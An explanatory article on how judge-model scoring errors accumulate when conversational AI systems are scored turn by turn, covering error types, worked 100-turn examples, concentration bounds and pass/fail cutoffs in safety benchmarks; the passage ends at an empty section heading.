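# How measurement error accumulates when a conversational system is scored turn by turn

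## Running scores, per-turn errors and the terms used to describe them

Developers and auditors of conversational AI systems often measure behaviour one turn at a time, a turn being one user message and the system's reply. A judge scores each reply. The judge can be a person but is now usually a language model working from a written scoring guide. Software combines these scores into a single figure for the conversation, called a running score, which it updates after every turn. No judge is exact, so every per-turn score contains some error, which carries into the running score. Whether these errors cancel, persist or grow depends on the kind of error and on the rule that combines the scores.

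Suppose a user talks with a support chatbot for 100 turns. A judge model rates the safety of each reply from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (fully safe), and a dashboard shows the average so far. The average is 0.91 after turn 40 and 0.86 after turn 100. Because the later average still includes the first 40 replies, the last 60 must have averaged about 0.83, which is a larger drop than the dashboard shows. The dashboard also can't show whether the chatbot became less safe, the judge became stricter as the conversation went on, or the later replies received low scores by chance.

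Some evaluations score each turn and then combine the scores. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) paired each chatbot reply with the user message before it and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 score every pair for safety. The averages of these scores closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. According to Microsoft's developer guide *Evaluate with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, the toolkit also scores each turn and aggregates the results. *Conversation evaluation*, the documentation for a similar tool called TruLens, shows how to average a per-turn relevance score but warns against averaging coherence, which is already a single judgment of the whole conversation.

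### Five ways to combine the scores

The total adds up all scores so far, and a count of violations is a total in which each turn contributes 0 or 1. The average divides the total by the number of turns. An exponentially weighted average gives recent turns more weight, with the weight shrinking by a fixed factor for each turn further back. The other two rules use a pass mark, say 0.5. "Every turn passed" is true until a reply scores below the mark, and "any turn failed" is true from that reply on.

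The table below shows the five rules applied to four scores, first in falling order and then in rising order. The weights in the third row double with each turn.

| Running score after turn 4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Every turn passed (mark 0.5) | no | no |
| Any turn failed (mark 0.5) | yes | yes |

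At the end, only the weighted average differs between the two conversations. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating multi-turn dialogue, criticizes plain averages for this reason, saying they are too lenient on conversations that get worse and unfair to those that improve. Its session score gives turn *i* a weight proportional to e^(γ(*i*−1)), where γ sets how fast the weight of older turns declines, and adds a term for the slope of the scores. However, weighting recent turns more heavily makes the average noisier. If the weights double at every turn, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of three turns, however long the conversation runs.

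The last two rows of the table give the same information, since one is true exactly when the other is false. Unlike the averages, they can't recover after a single low score. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) uses a similar rule. In this benchmark of 1,388 dialogues, GPT-4 scores every turn from 1 to 10, and the lowest score becomes the score of the whole dialogue.

The choice of scoring rule can change many verdicts. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated crisis conversations in which clinicians had written the user messages. Its standard rule checks only the final reply against a list of criteria. Under an alternative rule, a reply at any turn could satisfy a criterion, except that the criteria on harmful content required every turn to be free of harm. Applying the alternative rule to the same replies changed 202 of 1,500 judgments from multi-turn conversations,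 193 of them from "not met" to "met".

### What one score is made of

A simple model splits the score at turn *t* into four parts:

s_t = q_t + b + c + e_t

Here q_t is the true value, the score a perfect judge would give. The bias b shifts scores in the same direction on average. The shared error c is common to many turns but could differ in another conversation or set-up. The noise e_t varies from turn to turn and averages to zero.

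Weighing yourself every morning on a bathroom scale illustrates all four terms. Your body weight is the true value. If the factory set the scale to read half a kilo too high, that is bias. If the scale stands on a thick rug for a month, all of that month's readings are off by the same amount, which is shared error. Each reading also shifts a little with where you place your feet, which is noise. Averaging thirty of that month's readings reduces the noise but not the bias or the shared error.

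The boundary between b and c depends on which steps of the evaluation one imagines repeating. If a judge model is slightly too generous, its generosity is a bias for a team that will always use it, but a shared error for a team that picked it more or less arbitrarily from ten candidates, since another pick would have erred differently. Both distort the scores within a single conversation equally.

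### Standard error, confidence interval, false alarm

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average, and its square is the variance. The standard error measures how much the average itself would typically vary if one repeated the evaluation with the same number of fresh replies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of scores. If 25 replies have an average score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, which here gives a range from about 0.72 to 0.88. Of many intervals built this way, about 95 in 100 would contain the long-run average that they estimate.

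The long-run average of a judge's scores includes the judge's bias. Miller writes a score as a mean plus a random part that averages to zero, and any consistent bias in the judge becomes part of the mean. A confidence interval can therefore be narrow and correctly computed but centred on the wrong number.

The formula also assumes that the scores are independent. Miller checked what happens when they aren't, using DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for correlation between scores on questions about the same passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. Turns in one conversation share a topic, a user and a history, so their scores may not be independent either.

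A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed or gone wrong. If a team suspends the chatbot whenever a reply scores below 0.4, noise will sometimes push an acceptable reply below that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes false alarms rarer, but more real failures go undetected.

### Where the errors come from

The judge itself is partly random, so the same model can score the same reply differently on a second run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two replies was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median rate across tasks was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate was above 20% on 28% of the tasks. Yagubyan had picked pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so the test was hard, and some of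 the flips may reflect a preference for whichever reply came first. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested several judges on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

This matters less when many scores are averaged. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, a judge model scored 200 items per task ten times, and the confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate good systems from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between systems ranked next to each other.

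Systematic bias is harder to detect because repeating the measurement doesn't expose it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, uses "severity" for a rater's steady tendency to score low or high against a reference. It uses "dependability" for how well a score reproduces when the same judge scores again, which it describes as "consistency, not correctness". For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with humans. A judge that gives every reply 0.9 has no noise, but its scores can't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

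Detecting such leanings requires a second grader to score the same items. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression that predicts each score from who graded it and what they graded. If the grader's identity still affects the score after accounting for what was graded, the grader leans. Further terms can detect a preference for long answers or a model's preference for its own output. The paper's worked examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how large these leanings are in practice.

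Rein and colleagues compared the three judge models on their panel. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores 0.075 above the panel's average and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave scores 0.059 below it, so the choice between these two judges moves a system's score by 0.134. These figures compare the judges only with one another, so they don't establish which is closer to the truth. When a completely different panel scored the 25 systems, their ranking hardly changed, although the scores fell by 0.045 on average. A shift of that kind can leave a ranking intact but may change whether a system meets a fixed pass mark.

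Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compares the effects of noise and judge choice. On 141 safety items with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Differences between repeated runs were large for single items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance in the average, because they mostly cancelled out. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals that ignore judge and prompt choice miss the target value more often as the number of items grows, because more data narrows the interval without reducing the error that the items share.

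Simulated users are another source of error, because many evaluations use a language model in place of real people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such simulators with 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, told to act as "a human user", wrote 418 and made language errors at less than a quarter of the real users' rate. Most simulators wrote more than real users, although UserLM, which was trained on real user messages, wrote only 90 words. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and volunteered more context. Liu and colleagues infer that evaluations with simulated users may be too optimistic. In terms of the model above, even if every score in such a conversation were exact, the average would still be a biased estimate of how the chatbot treats real people.

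Scores also vary by chance because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can draw a good answer today and a poor one tomorrow. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of test questions, and found that prediction noise is typically the larger of the two when comparing two models on the same questions. The standard remedy is to have the model answer each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. In a conversation, a different reply at turn 5 leads to a different user message at turn 6, so averaging out prediction noise requires rerunning the whole conversation. This variation counts as error when one conversation is used to estimate how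 the chatbot tends to behave, but not when the aim is to score that particular conversation.

### Errors in the score and changes in the system

If a chatbot gives worse advice at turn 80 than at turn 10, the model treats this as a fall in q_t, not as an error of any kind. The scores would fall even if the judge scored every reply perfectly. Such declines do occur in long conversations, so a downward drift on a dashboard isn't always caused by the judge.

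Telling the two apart requires a trustworthy measure of q_t, which can be hard to get. Rein and colleagues found that the models scored 0.685 on multi-turn conversations and 0.742 on single exchanges. They did not interpret this as a decline over turns, since the longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding criteria. To settle the question, they had asked three clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual replies. The clinicians' agreement had a kappa of about 0.03, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same clinicians had reached 0.64 when they checked final replies against specific criteria. Rein and colleagues withdrew the per-turn ratings.

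A kappa near zero can mean that raters are guessing, but kappa also drops sharply when nearly every item gets the same label. This happened with one of the paper's other criteria, where the clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time but kappa was only 0.274. In both cases, the ratings provide very little to check a judge model against.

### The conversation as a dependent series

The formulas so far treat a conversation as a set of separate scores. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that the unit of analysis should instead be the whole course of the interaction. The paper is a discussion piece for *The American Statistician* and offers a framework but no new data.

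Xie splits each completed exchange into three parts. The text that the model receives at turn t, including any context, is P_t. Its reply is R_t, and whatever comes back afterwards from the user, a tool or the surroundings is U_t. If reply 40 annoys the user, their annoyed answer is U_40 and becomes part of the next context, P_41. The response R_t is drawn from a distribution that depends on the prompt and everything before it. The score S_t is a function of the current exchange and the history. Because each exchange affects the next, the scores are statistically dependent.

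Many standard guarantees rest on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations carries no information. You can shuffle 100 unrelated test questions without losing anything, but a conversation stops making sense if you shuffle its turns. Scoring each turn in isolation, as the mental-health audit did, doesn't remove the dependence, because the chatbot had the conversation history when it wrote each reply, even if the judge didn't. It also makes some replies harder to judge, since "Yes, that sounds like a good plan" can be harmless or alarming depending on the plan.

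Xie also distinguishes a model's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own words, from a procedure's validity, which is whether a stated 95% really is 95% under the conditions of use. Those conditions include dependent turns and users who adapt to what they read. For monitoring, Xie defines an alarm as the first turn at which some statistic of the scores so far exceeds a threshold, which is set to control false alarms while the system behaves normally. A change should be defined as a shift in how the scores behave given the past. For example, a low score may be normal for a given chatbot right after a hostile message but not after a friendly one.

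Xie's notation has no separate term for the judge's error. S_t is the scoring function's output, so a chatbot that gets worse and a judge that gets stricter can produce the same series of scores and set off the same alarm.

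## A 100-turn conversation worked through: how errors add up in a total and an average

In this invented example, a chatbot answers 100 messages, and every reply deserves a score of exactly 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect judge would give a total of 70 and an average of 0.70. Each case below introduces only one kind of judging error, to show its effect separately.

At a given length, the total and the average carry the same information. After 100 turns, an error of 2 points in the total is an error of 0.02 in the average. As the conversation gets longer, the error in the total can grow while the error in the average shrinks. This happens when the error in the total grows more slowly than the number of turns. If it grows faster, both errors get worse.

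### The variance of a sum

Start with two turns whose errors, e_1 and e_2, each average zero. Squaring their sum gives

(e_1 + e_2)² = e_1² + e_2² + 2·e_1·e_2

The long-run average of the left side is the variance of the sum. On the right, the two squares average to the variances of the single errors, and the product e_1·e_2 averages to their covariance. The covariance is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are independent. It equals the correlation between the errors multiplied by their two standard deviations. The same expansion for n turns gives

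Var(e_1 + … + e_n) = sum of all Var(e_t) + 2 × sum of Cov(e_s, e_t) over all pairs s < t

For the average, divide this by n².

The variance of a total over 100 turns is the sum of 100 variances and 9,900 covariances, because each of the 4,950 pairs of turns counts twice. Even very weak correlations can therefore matter. Suppose the noise in each turn's score has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a variance of 0.04, and the noise in every pair of turns has a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice in any plot. The variances add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4 and the covariances add up to 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 3.96, so the correlation nearly doubles the variance of the total.

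A more general version of this formula appears in the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, a standard reference in the physical sciences from an international committee, JCGM (2008). Its "law of propagation of uncertainty" gives each input a sensitivity coefficient c_i, which is how far the result moves when that input moves by one unit. If u_i is the standard deviation of the error in input i, and r_ij is the correlation between the errors in inputs i and j, the variance of the result is

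u² = sum of c_i²·u_i² + 2 × sum of c_i·c_j·u_i·u_j·r_ij over all pairs i < j

Every coefficient is 1 in a total and 1/100 in an average of 100 turns. In an exponentially weighted average, the coefficients are smaller for older turns. The law is a first-order approximation in general, but it is exact for weighted sums like these three. It doesn't fit a rule like the one in MT-Bench-101, where the lowest turn score becomes the score for the whole conversation.

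### Noise that cancels, and noise that cancels more slowly

If the noise is independent from turn to turn, all covariances are zero. The total then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and the average has a standard deviation of 0.02. Because positive and negative errors partly cancel, the judge's total is typically off from the true 70 by about 2 points rather than 20. For a conversation of n turns, the standard deviation of the total is 0.2·√n. Quadrupling the length to 400 turns doubles the standard deviation of the total to 4 and halves that of the average to 0.01.

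Errors at neighbouring turns may well resemble each other. A judge that mistakes a user's joke at turn 30 for a threat may remain too strict for the next few replies. Suppose the lag-1 autocorrelation of the noise is 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further turn of distance, to 0.25 for turns two apart, 0.125 for turns three apart and so on. There are 99 pairs of neighbours, 98 pairs two turns apart and 97 pairs three turns apart, so the covariance terms add

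2 × (99 × 0.5 + 98 × 0.25 + 97 × 0.125 + …) = 196

to the 100 variance terms. The variance of the total is then 296 × 0.04 = 11.84, and its standard deviation is about 3.4. For the average it is 0.034, roughly what 34 independent turns would give.

The error still grows with the square root of n, because each turn's noise is noticeably correlated with only a handful of neighbours, however long the conversation runs. In a long conversation, autocorrelation multiplies the total's standard deviation by √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the lag-1 value, which is a factor of 1.73 for ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.9, the total after 100 turns would have a standard deviation of 8.3. Negative autocorrelation reduces the error. If a judge tends to follow an overly harsh score with an overly lenient one, with ρ = −0.5, the total would have a standard deviation of only about 1.2.

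The error in the total depends on how long the correlation lasts as well as on its lag-1 value. If neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.5 and turns further apart have none, the variance of the total is 0.04 × (100 + 99) = 7.96. A correlation of 0.01 between all pairs gives the same variance at 100 turns, but in a long enough conversation, weak correlation that persists adds more error than strong correlation that dies out quickly. At 400 turns, the standard deviation of the total is 5.7 when only neighbours are correlated and 8.9 when all pairs are.

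For readings that are correlated in time, JCGM refers readers to methods designed for such series.

### Errors that every turn has in common

Suppose instead that the judge scores every reply 0.03 too high and makes no other error. The total is then 73 instead of 70, and the average is 0.73 instead of 0.70. The errors don't cancel because they are all in the same direction, so the error in the total grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the error in the average stays at 0.03 however long the conversation is.

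If the judge instead has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.05, each variance and each covariance is 0.0025. The 100 variances contribute 0.25 to the variance of the total, and the 9,900 covariances contribute 24.75. The variance of the total is therefore 25, which gives a standard deviation of 5 for the total and 0.05 for the average.

JCGM works through a similar example with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each. A technician calibrates all ten against one standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. The uncertainty for the chain is 1 ohm, because if the standard is slightly off, all ten resistors are off by the same amount. Treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms. Similarly, when one judge model scores 100 turns, any consistent error in its scoring affects all 100 scores.

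JCGM also recommends entering the common cause as a separate input, which avoids the 9,900 covariances. Splitting a score into q_t + b + c + e_t makes the shared error c a separate input. It then enters the total once, with a sensitivity coefficient of 100, and contributes 100² × 0.0025 = 25 as before.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, four times that of the shared error, but after 100 turns it contributes less error to the average. The two contribute equally at turn 16, where the noise in the average has fallen to 0.2/√16 = 0.05. The constant bias of 0.03 exceeds the noise from turn 45. If a judge has all three errors, the noise accounts for 92% of the mean squared error in a single score but only about 11% in the average of 100 scores. Halving the noise, for instance by scoring every reply four times, would reduce the typical error of that average only from 0.062 to 0.059. Messing's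 data on real judges showed the same pattern.

JCGM says to subtract a bias of known size rather than leave it in and report a wider interval. A total of 73 from a judge known to be 0.03 too generous per turn becomes 70. Any error in the correction is also the same on every turn, so misjudging the bias by 0.01 shifts the corrected total by one point.

### Errors that grow or wander

A judge may also change during the conversation. Suppose it becomes 0.001 stricter with each turn, so that it is 0.001 too low at turn 1 and 0.1 too low at turn 100. The total is then too low by

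0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 0.001 × 5,050 = 5.05

and the average by about 0.05, half of the bias at the last turn. The sum in brackets is n(n + 1)/2, so the error in the total grows with the square of n and the error in the average grows in proportion to n. A longer conversation makes both worse.

An error can also wander with no preferred direction. In a random walk, the error at each turn is the error at the previous turn plus a small random step. Let the steps be independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. A step at turn 1 stays in all 100 scores, a step at turn 2 stays in 99, and a step at turn 100 affects only the last one. If the steps are u_1, u_2 and so on, the error in the total is

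100·u_1 + 99·u_2 + … + 1·u_100

Since the steps are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The squares from 1 to 100 sum to 338,350, and multiplying by 0.02² gives a variance of 135.3. The standard deviation of the total is therefore about 11.6, and that of the average is about 0.12. The sum of squares grows like n³/3, so the standard deviation of the total grows like n^(3/2) and that of the average like √n.

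At turn 100 the wandering error has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, the same as the independent noise, so the two judges are equally unreliable on the last score. But the wandering judge's total is almost six times as uncertain, because its errors persist from turn to turn instead of cancelling.

The table gives the displacement of the score for the two biases and the standard deviation for the other errors.

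| Kind of error | Total, 100 turns | Average, 100 turns | Average, 400 turns | Growth of the total | Growth of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | √n | 1/√n |
| Same noise, lag-1 autocorrelation 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.034 | 0.017 | √n | 1/√n |
| Constant bias of 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | n | none |
| Shared error, standard deviation 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | n | none |
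| Bias growing by 0.001 a turn | 5.05 | 0.051 | 0.20 | n² | n |
| Random walk, steps of 0.02 | 11.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 | n^(3/2) | √n |

The growth rates in the last two rows can't continue indefinitely on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply is worth 0.7, a judge can score it at most 0.7 too low, so the growing bias would have to level off by turn 700. The random walk would reach the ends of the scale earlier, so the figure for 400 turns is already somewhat too large.

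A team with only the 100 scores could easily miss these differences, because the usual standard-error formula gives nearly the same result in every case. The shared error adds the same amount to every score, which leaves their spread unchanged. With independent noise plus the shared error, the formula therefore still gives about 0.020, while the typical error of the average is 0.054. The growing bias raises the standard deviation of the scores only from 0.200 to 0.202, so the formula again gives 0.020, and the typical error is again 0.054. With noise plus the random walk, the formula gives about 0.022, while the typical error is 0.118. With the autocorrelated noise, the formula gives 0.020, while the typical error is 0.034.

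### Why an exponentially weighted average settles

An exponentially weighted average updates by a simple rule:

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × new score

Take λ = 0.1, so that each new score has a weight of 10% and everything before it has 90%. The error in the average follows the same rule. Each turn shrinks the old error to 90% of its size and mixes in 10% of a fresh one. With independent noise, the variances therefore follow

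new variance = 0.81 × old variance + 0.01 × 0.04

These two effects balance when the variance is 0.0004/0.19, or about 0.0021. The variance falls when it is above that level, because each turn removes more variance than it adds, and rises when it is below. If the average starts at the first score, its standard deviation is 0.2 at turn 1, 0.053 at turn 20 and 0.046 from about turn 40 onwards. In general, the variance settles at λ/(2 − λ) times the variance of one score, which for λ = 0.1 equals the variance of a plain average of 19 turns.

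The plain average's standard deviation falls below that level after turn 19 and reaches 0.02 at turn 100, but the weighted average responds much faster when the chatbot really changes. If the true value of the replies falls from 0.7 to 0.5 after turn 80, then by turn 100 the plain average has dropped by only 0.04, or two of its own standard deviations, while the weighted average has dropped by about 0.18, or almost four of its own.

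Other errors settle at different levels, or don't settle at all. The autocorrelated noise gives the weighted average a standard deviation of 0.075. The constant bias and the shared error carry over at full size, 0.03 and 0.05. The growing bias keeps growing in the weighted average with a lag of nine turns, so at turn 100 the weighted average is 0.091 too low, compared with 0.051 for the plain average. For the random walk, the figures are 0.19 and 0.12. Giving old turns less weight is a disadvantage with these two errors, because the judge was most accurate early in the conversation.

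### How far off the total can be at turn 100

A team that has to act on the total may want to know a limit that the error rarely exceeds, as well as the typical error. The error has a 5% chance of exceeding the limits below in either direction. These limits apply when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the team fixed the length at 100 turns before the conversation began.

If we assume nothing about the judge, we know only that the judge's total lies between 0 and 100. Since the true total is 70, the error lies between −70 and +30. This range always holds, but it is almost always too wide to be useful.

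At the other extreme, one can assume that the total error follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem makes reasonable for a sum of many independent errors of similar size. The limit on the total error is then 1.96 × 2.0, or about 3.9. This limit is approximate for a conversation of finite length, and it is least reliable if the judge is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, because then a few rare errors determine the total.

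Limits that are guaranteed at any length are also possible. The best-known one goes back to 1963, in a paper reprinted as Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, and in its simplest form it needs only the range of each error. A reply worth 0.7 can receive any score from 0 to 1, so its error lies between −0.7 and +0.3. The range is 1, as it would be for any other true value. For n independent errors of range 1 that average zero, the two-sided formula, as stated in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, becomes

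probability that the total error is at least x, in either direction ≤ 2·exp(−2x²/n)

Setting the right side to 0.05 with n = 100 gives x = √(50 × ln 40), which is about 13.6.

That is more than three times the normal limit, mostly because the formula doesn't account for how small the noise actually is. It has to hold even when an error with a range of 1 has a standard deviation as high as 0.5, as it would if the error were equally likely to be −½ or +½. The total would then have a standard deviation of 5.

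Bernstein's inequality makes use of the variance. If V is the variance of the total and no single error exceeds a in size, the probability is at most

2·exp(−x² / (2·(V + a·x/3)))

With V = 4 and a = 1, this gives a limit of about 6.8. The term a·x/3 allows for rare large errors. If the errors could never exceed 0.5 in size, the limit would fall to about 6.1.

| Basis of the limit | Limit on the total | Limit on the average |
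| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends of the scale only | −70 to +30 | −0.70 to +0.30 |
| Range of each error (Hoeffding) | ±13.6 | ±0.136 |
| Variance and largest error (Bernstein) | ±6.8 | ±0.068 |
| Normal approximation | ±3.9 | ±0.039 |

These versions of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's limits require independent errors, which is hard to defend for turns in one conversation. *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables* (Azuma, 1967) allows the errors to depend on one another, as long as each one averages zero given everything that came before it. Mathematicians call such errors martingale differences. For example, the judge could be noisier after a hostile message than after a friendly one, provided that its errors average zero in both cases.

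If no error exceeds K in size, Azuma shows that the average value of exp(h × total error) is at most exp(h²·n·K²/2) for any number h. When the total error is at least x, that exponential is at least exp(h·x), so the probability of a total error that large is at most exp(h²·n·K²/2 − h·x). Choosing h = x/(n·K²) minimizes this bound, giving exp(−x²/(2·n·K²)) for each direction. Errors within ±½ give the same limit of 13.6 as before. If the errors are known only to lie within ±1, the limit is 27.2.

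Azuma's result also covers weighted sums. For the exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.1, it gives a limit of about 0.31 when each error is within ±½, while the normal approximation gives 0.09.

The errors in the example run from −0.7 to +0.3, so Azuma's symmetric condition doesn't fit them well. *On Hoeffding's Inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) restates Hoeffding's limit for martingale differences between −p and 1 − p. The example is the case p = 0.7, so 13.6 holds here without independence. Bentkus concludes that this kind of dependence barely affects the limits. The paper also proves sharper limits by comparing the total with a series of biased coin tosses. For 100 errors between −½ and +½, the sharper result lowers 13.6 to about 12.2. A version that uses the variance lowers 6.8 to a little over 6.

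*On Tail Probabilities for Martingales* (Freedman, 1975) extends Bernstein's inequality to martingales, as Azuma had extended Hoeffding's. The variance V becomes the sum of each error's variance given the past. If this sum can't exceed 4, the limit is still 6.8. If the standard deviation of the noise instead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for up to 20 turns after an argument with the user, the sum could reach 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.09 = 5, and the limit would be about 7.4.

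None of the other five cases in the example meets the condition that each error averages zero given the past. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, an error of +0.2 at one turn means the next error averages +0.1. With a constant bias of 0.03, the next error averages 0.03 whatever came before. A shared error, a growing bias and a random walk also make the next error partly predictable.

If the noise is autocorrelated but a team uses the normal limit of 3.9 for independent noise, the total will exceed that limit in about 25% of conversations instead of 5%. With independent noise plus the shared error, the total will exceed it in 47%. The total of the random walk would exceed even the cautious limit of 13.6 in roughly 24% of conversations.

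Some of these violations can be corrected. One can subtract a known bias before the calculation. If the noise is autocorrelated so that each error is on average half the previous one, one can split each error into the part that the previous error predicts and a new part, e_t − 0.5·e_(t−1), which averages zero given the past. The total of the errors is then twice the total of the new parts, apart from a small correction at the two ends of the conversation. The range-based limit therefore doubles to about 27, but this method requires knowing the autocorrelation. No such step removes a shared error, which is a single random draw for the whole conversation.

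These limits apply to a total that the team checks only once. If the team checks after every turn, noise alone could push the total past a limit at any of 100 checks, so the team needs wider limits that hold across all the turns together.

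## Pass or fail verdicts on conversations: a threshold on the average, or a single bad turn

A team deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to release often needs a pass or fail verdict for each conversation. One common rule fails a conversation if its average score is below a cutoff, and another fails it if any single reply is bad. Under the first rule, an error of 0.05 in the average can reverse the verdict when the average is close to the cutoff, but makes no difference when it is far away.

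### A cutoff on the average

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models that handle images and text to stay safe over several turns. Its test set has 3,227 dialogues of 1 to 10 turns, averaging 6.34. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, reads the conversation so far and scores each reply from −3 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. A dialogue passes on safety if its turns average at least 2.8, and on helpfulness if they average at least 2.5. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's safety pass rate from 24.7% to 64.9%.

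A cutoff of 2.8 is close to the top of the scale. The scoring guide gives negative scores only to harmful replies, with −3 for instructions that someone could act on. A bare refusal gets 0, a correct refusal that lectures the user gets 2, and only a firm, neutral and concise one gets 3. A model that lectures at every turn therefore averages 2.0 and fails on safety without saying anything harmful.

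Longer conversations can pass on the average with worse replies in them. An average of 2.8 allows a conversation to lose 0.2 points per turn from the maximum of 3. Over 10 turns that is 2 points, so a conversation can pass with a single reply scored 1 if the rest are perfect, but not with one scored 0. Over 30 turns it is 6 points, enough for one reply with the worst possible score among 29 perfect ones, and over 100 turns a conversation can pass with three such replies. Dialogues as short as those of Hu and colleagues can't pass on the average if any reply has a negative score. This is consistent with their results, in which 71.8% of the trained 7B model's dialogues contained no unsafe reply, more than the 64.9% that passed on the average.

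Judging errors matter most for conversations near the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 2.8, the true mean of a conversation's safety scores is 2.9, and the noise in each turn's score has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 10 turns, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√10 = 0.158, so the cutoff is 0.63 standard errors below the true mean and the conversation wrongly fails about 26% of the time. After 100 turns, the standard error is 0.05 and the conversation wrongly fails about 2% of the time.

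Adding a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the combined standard deviation to √(0.158² + 0.2²) = 0.255 after 10 turns and to 0.206 after 100. The chance of a wrongful failure is then 35% after 10 turns and 31% after 100. More turns barely help, because the shared error alone keeps the chance at about 31%. If instead the judge scores every reply 0.15 too low, the average settles at 2.75, below the cutoff, and a longer conversation makes the wrong verdict more likely.

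| Errors in the judge's scores | Wrongly fails, 10 turns | Wrongly fails, 100 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 26% | 2% |
| Noise plus shared error, standard deviation 0.2 | 35% | 31% |
| Noise plus constant bias of −0.15 | 62% | 84% |

If the shared error affects a whole test rather than one conversation, the 31% is an average across tests. Nearly all such conversations fail in some tests and nearly all pass in others, rather than 31 of 100 failing in every test.

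These figures assume a normal distribution, which fits poorly when the mean is near the top of the scale. If one score in thirty is 0 and the rest are 3, the mean is again 2.9 and the standard deviation is 0.54. The exact chance of failing is then 29% at 10 turns, where a single 0 fails the conversation, and 5% at 100 turns.

Hu and colleagues checked the judge by having three people annotate each of 200 dialogues. Quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.87 for both safety and helpfulness. The judge matched the annotators on the final verdict in 89% of dialogues, compared with 91% agreement between humans. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, reached 90%.

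A disagreement of 11% amounts to 22 dialogues. If the judge had wrongly failed all 22, the sample's true pass rate would be 11 points above the measured one. If it had wrongly failed 11 and wrongly passed 11, the measured rate would be correct. The agreement figure would be the same in both cases. SaFeR-VLM, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, had a pass rate of 55.2%, 9.7 points below the new method's. Judging errors could account for a gap of that size only if their net effect on the pass rate differed between the two models.

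Hu and colleagues also moved the cutoffs up and down, with these results for the 7B models:

| Safety cutoff | Untrained model passes | SaFeR-VLM passes | SaFeR-Steer passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 32.7% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| 2.8 | 24.7% | 55.2% | 64.9% |
| 3.0 | 16.1% | 37.6% | 45.2% |

The three models rank in the same order in every row, but their pass rates vary a lot. Raising the cutoff by 0.2 lowers SaFeR-Steer's pass rate by almost 20 points. A judge that was 0.2 too strict would have much the same effect, so the ranking is much better supported than a statement such as "65% of dialogues are safe". At a cutoff of 3.0, a dialogue passes only if every reply gets the top score, so the threshold on the average becomes a single-failure rule.

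### One bad turn

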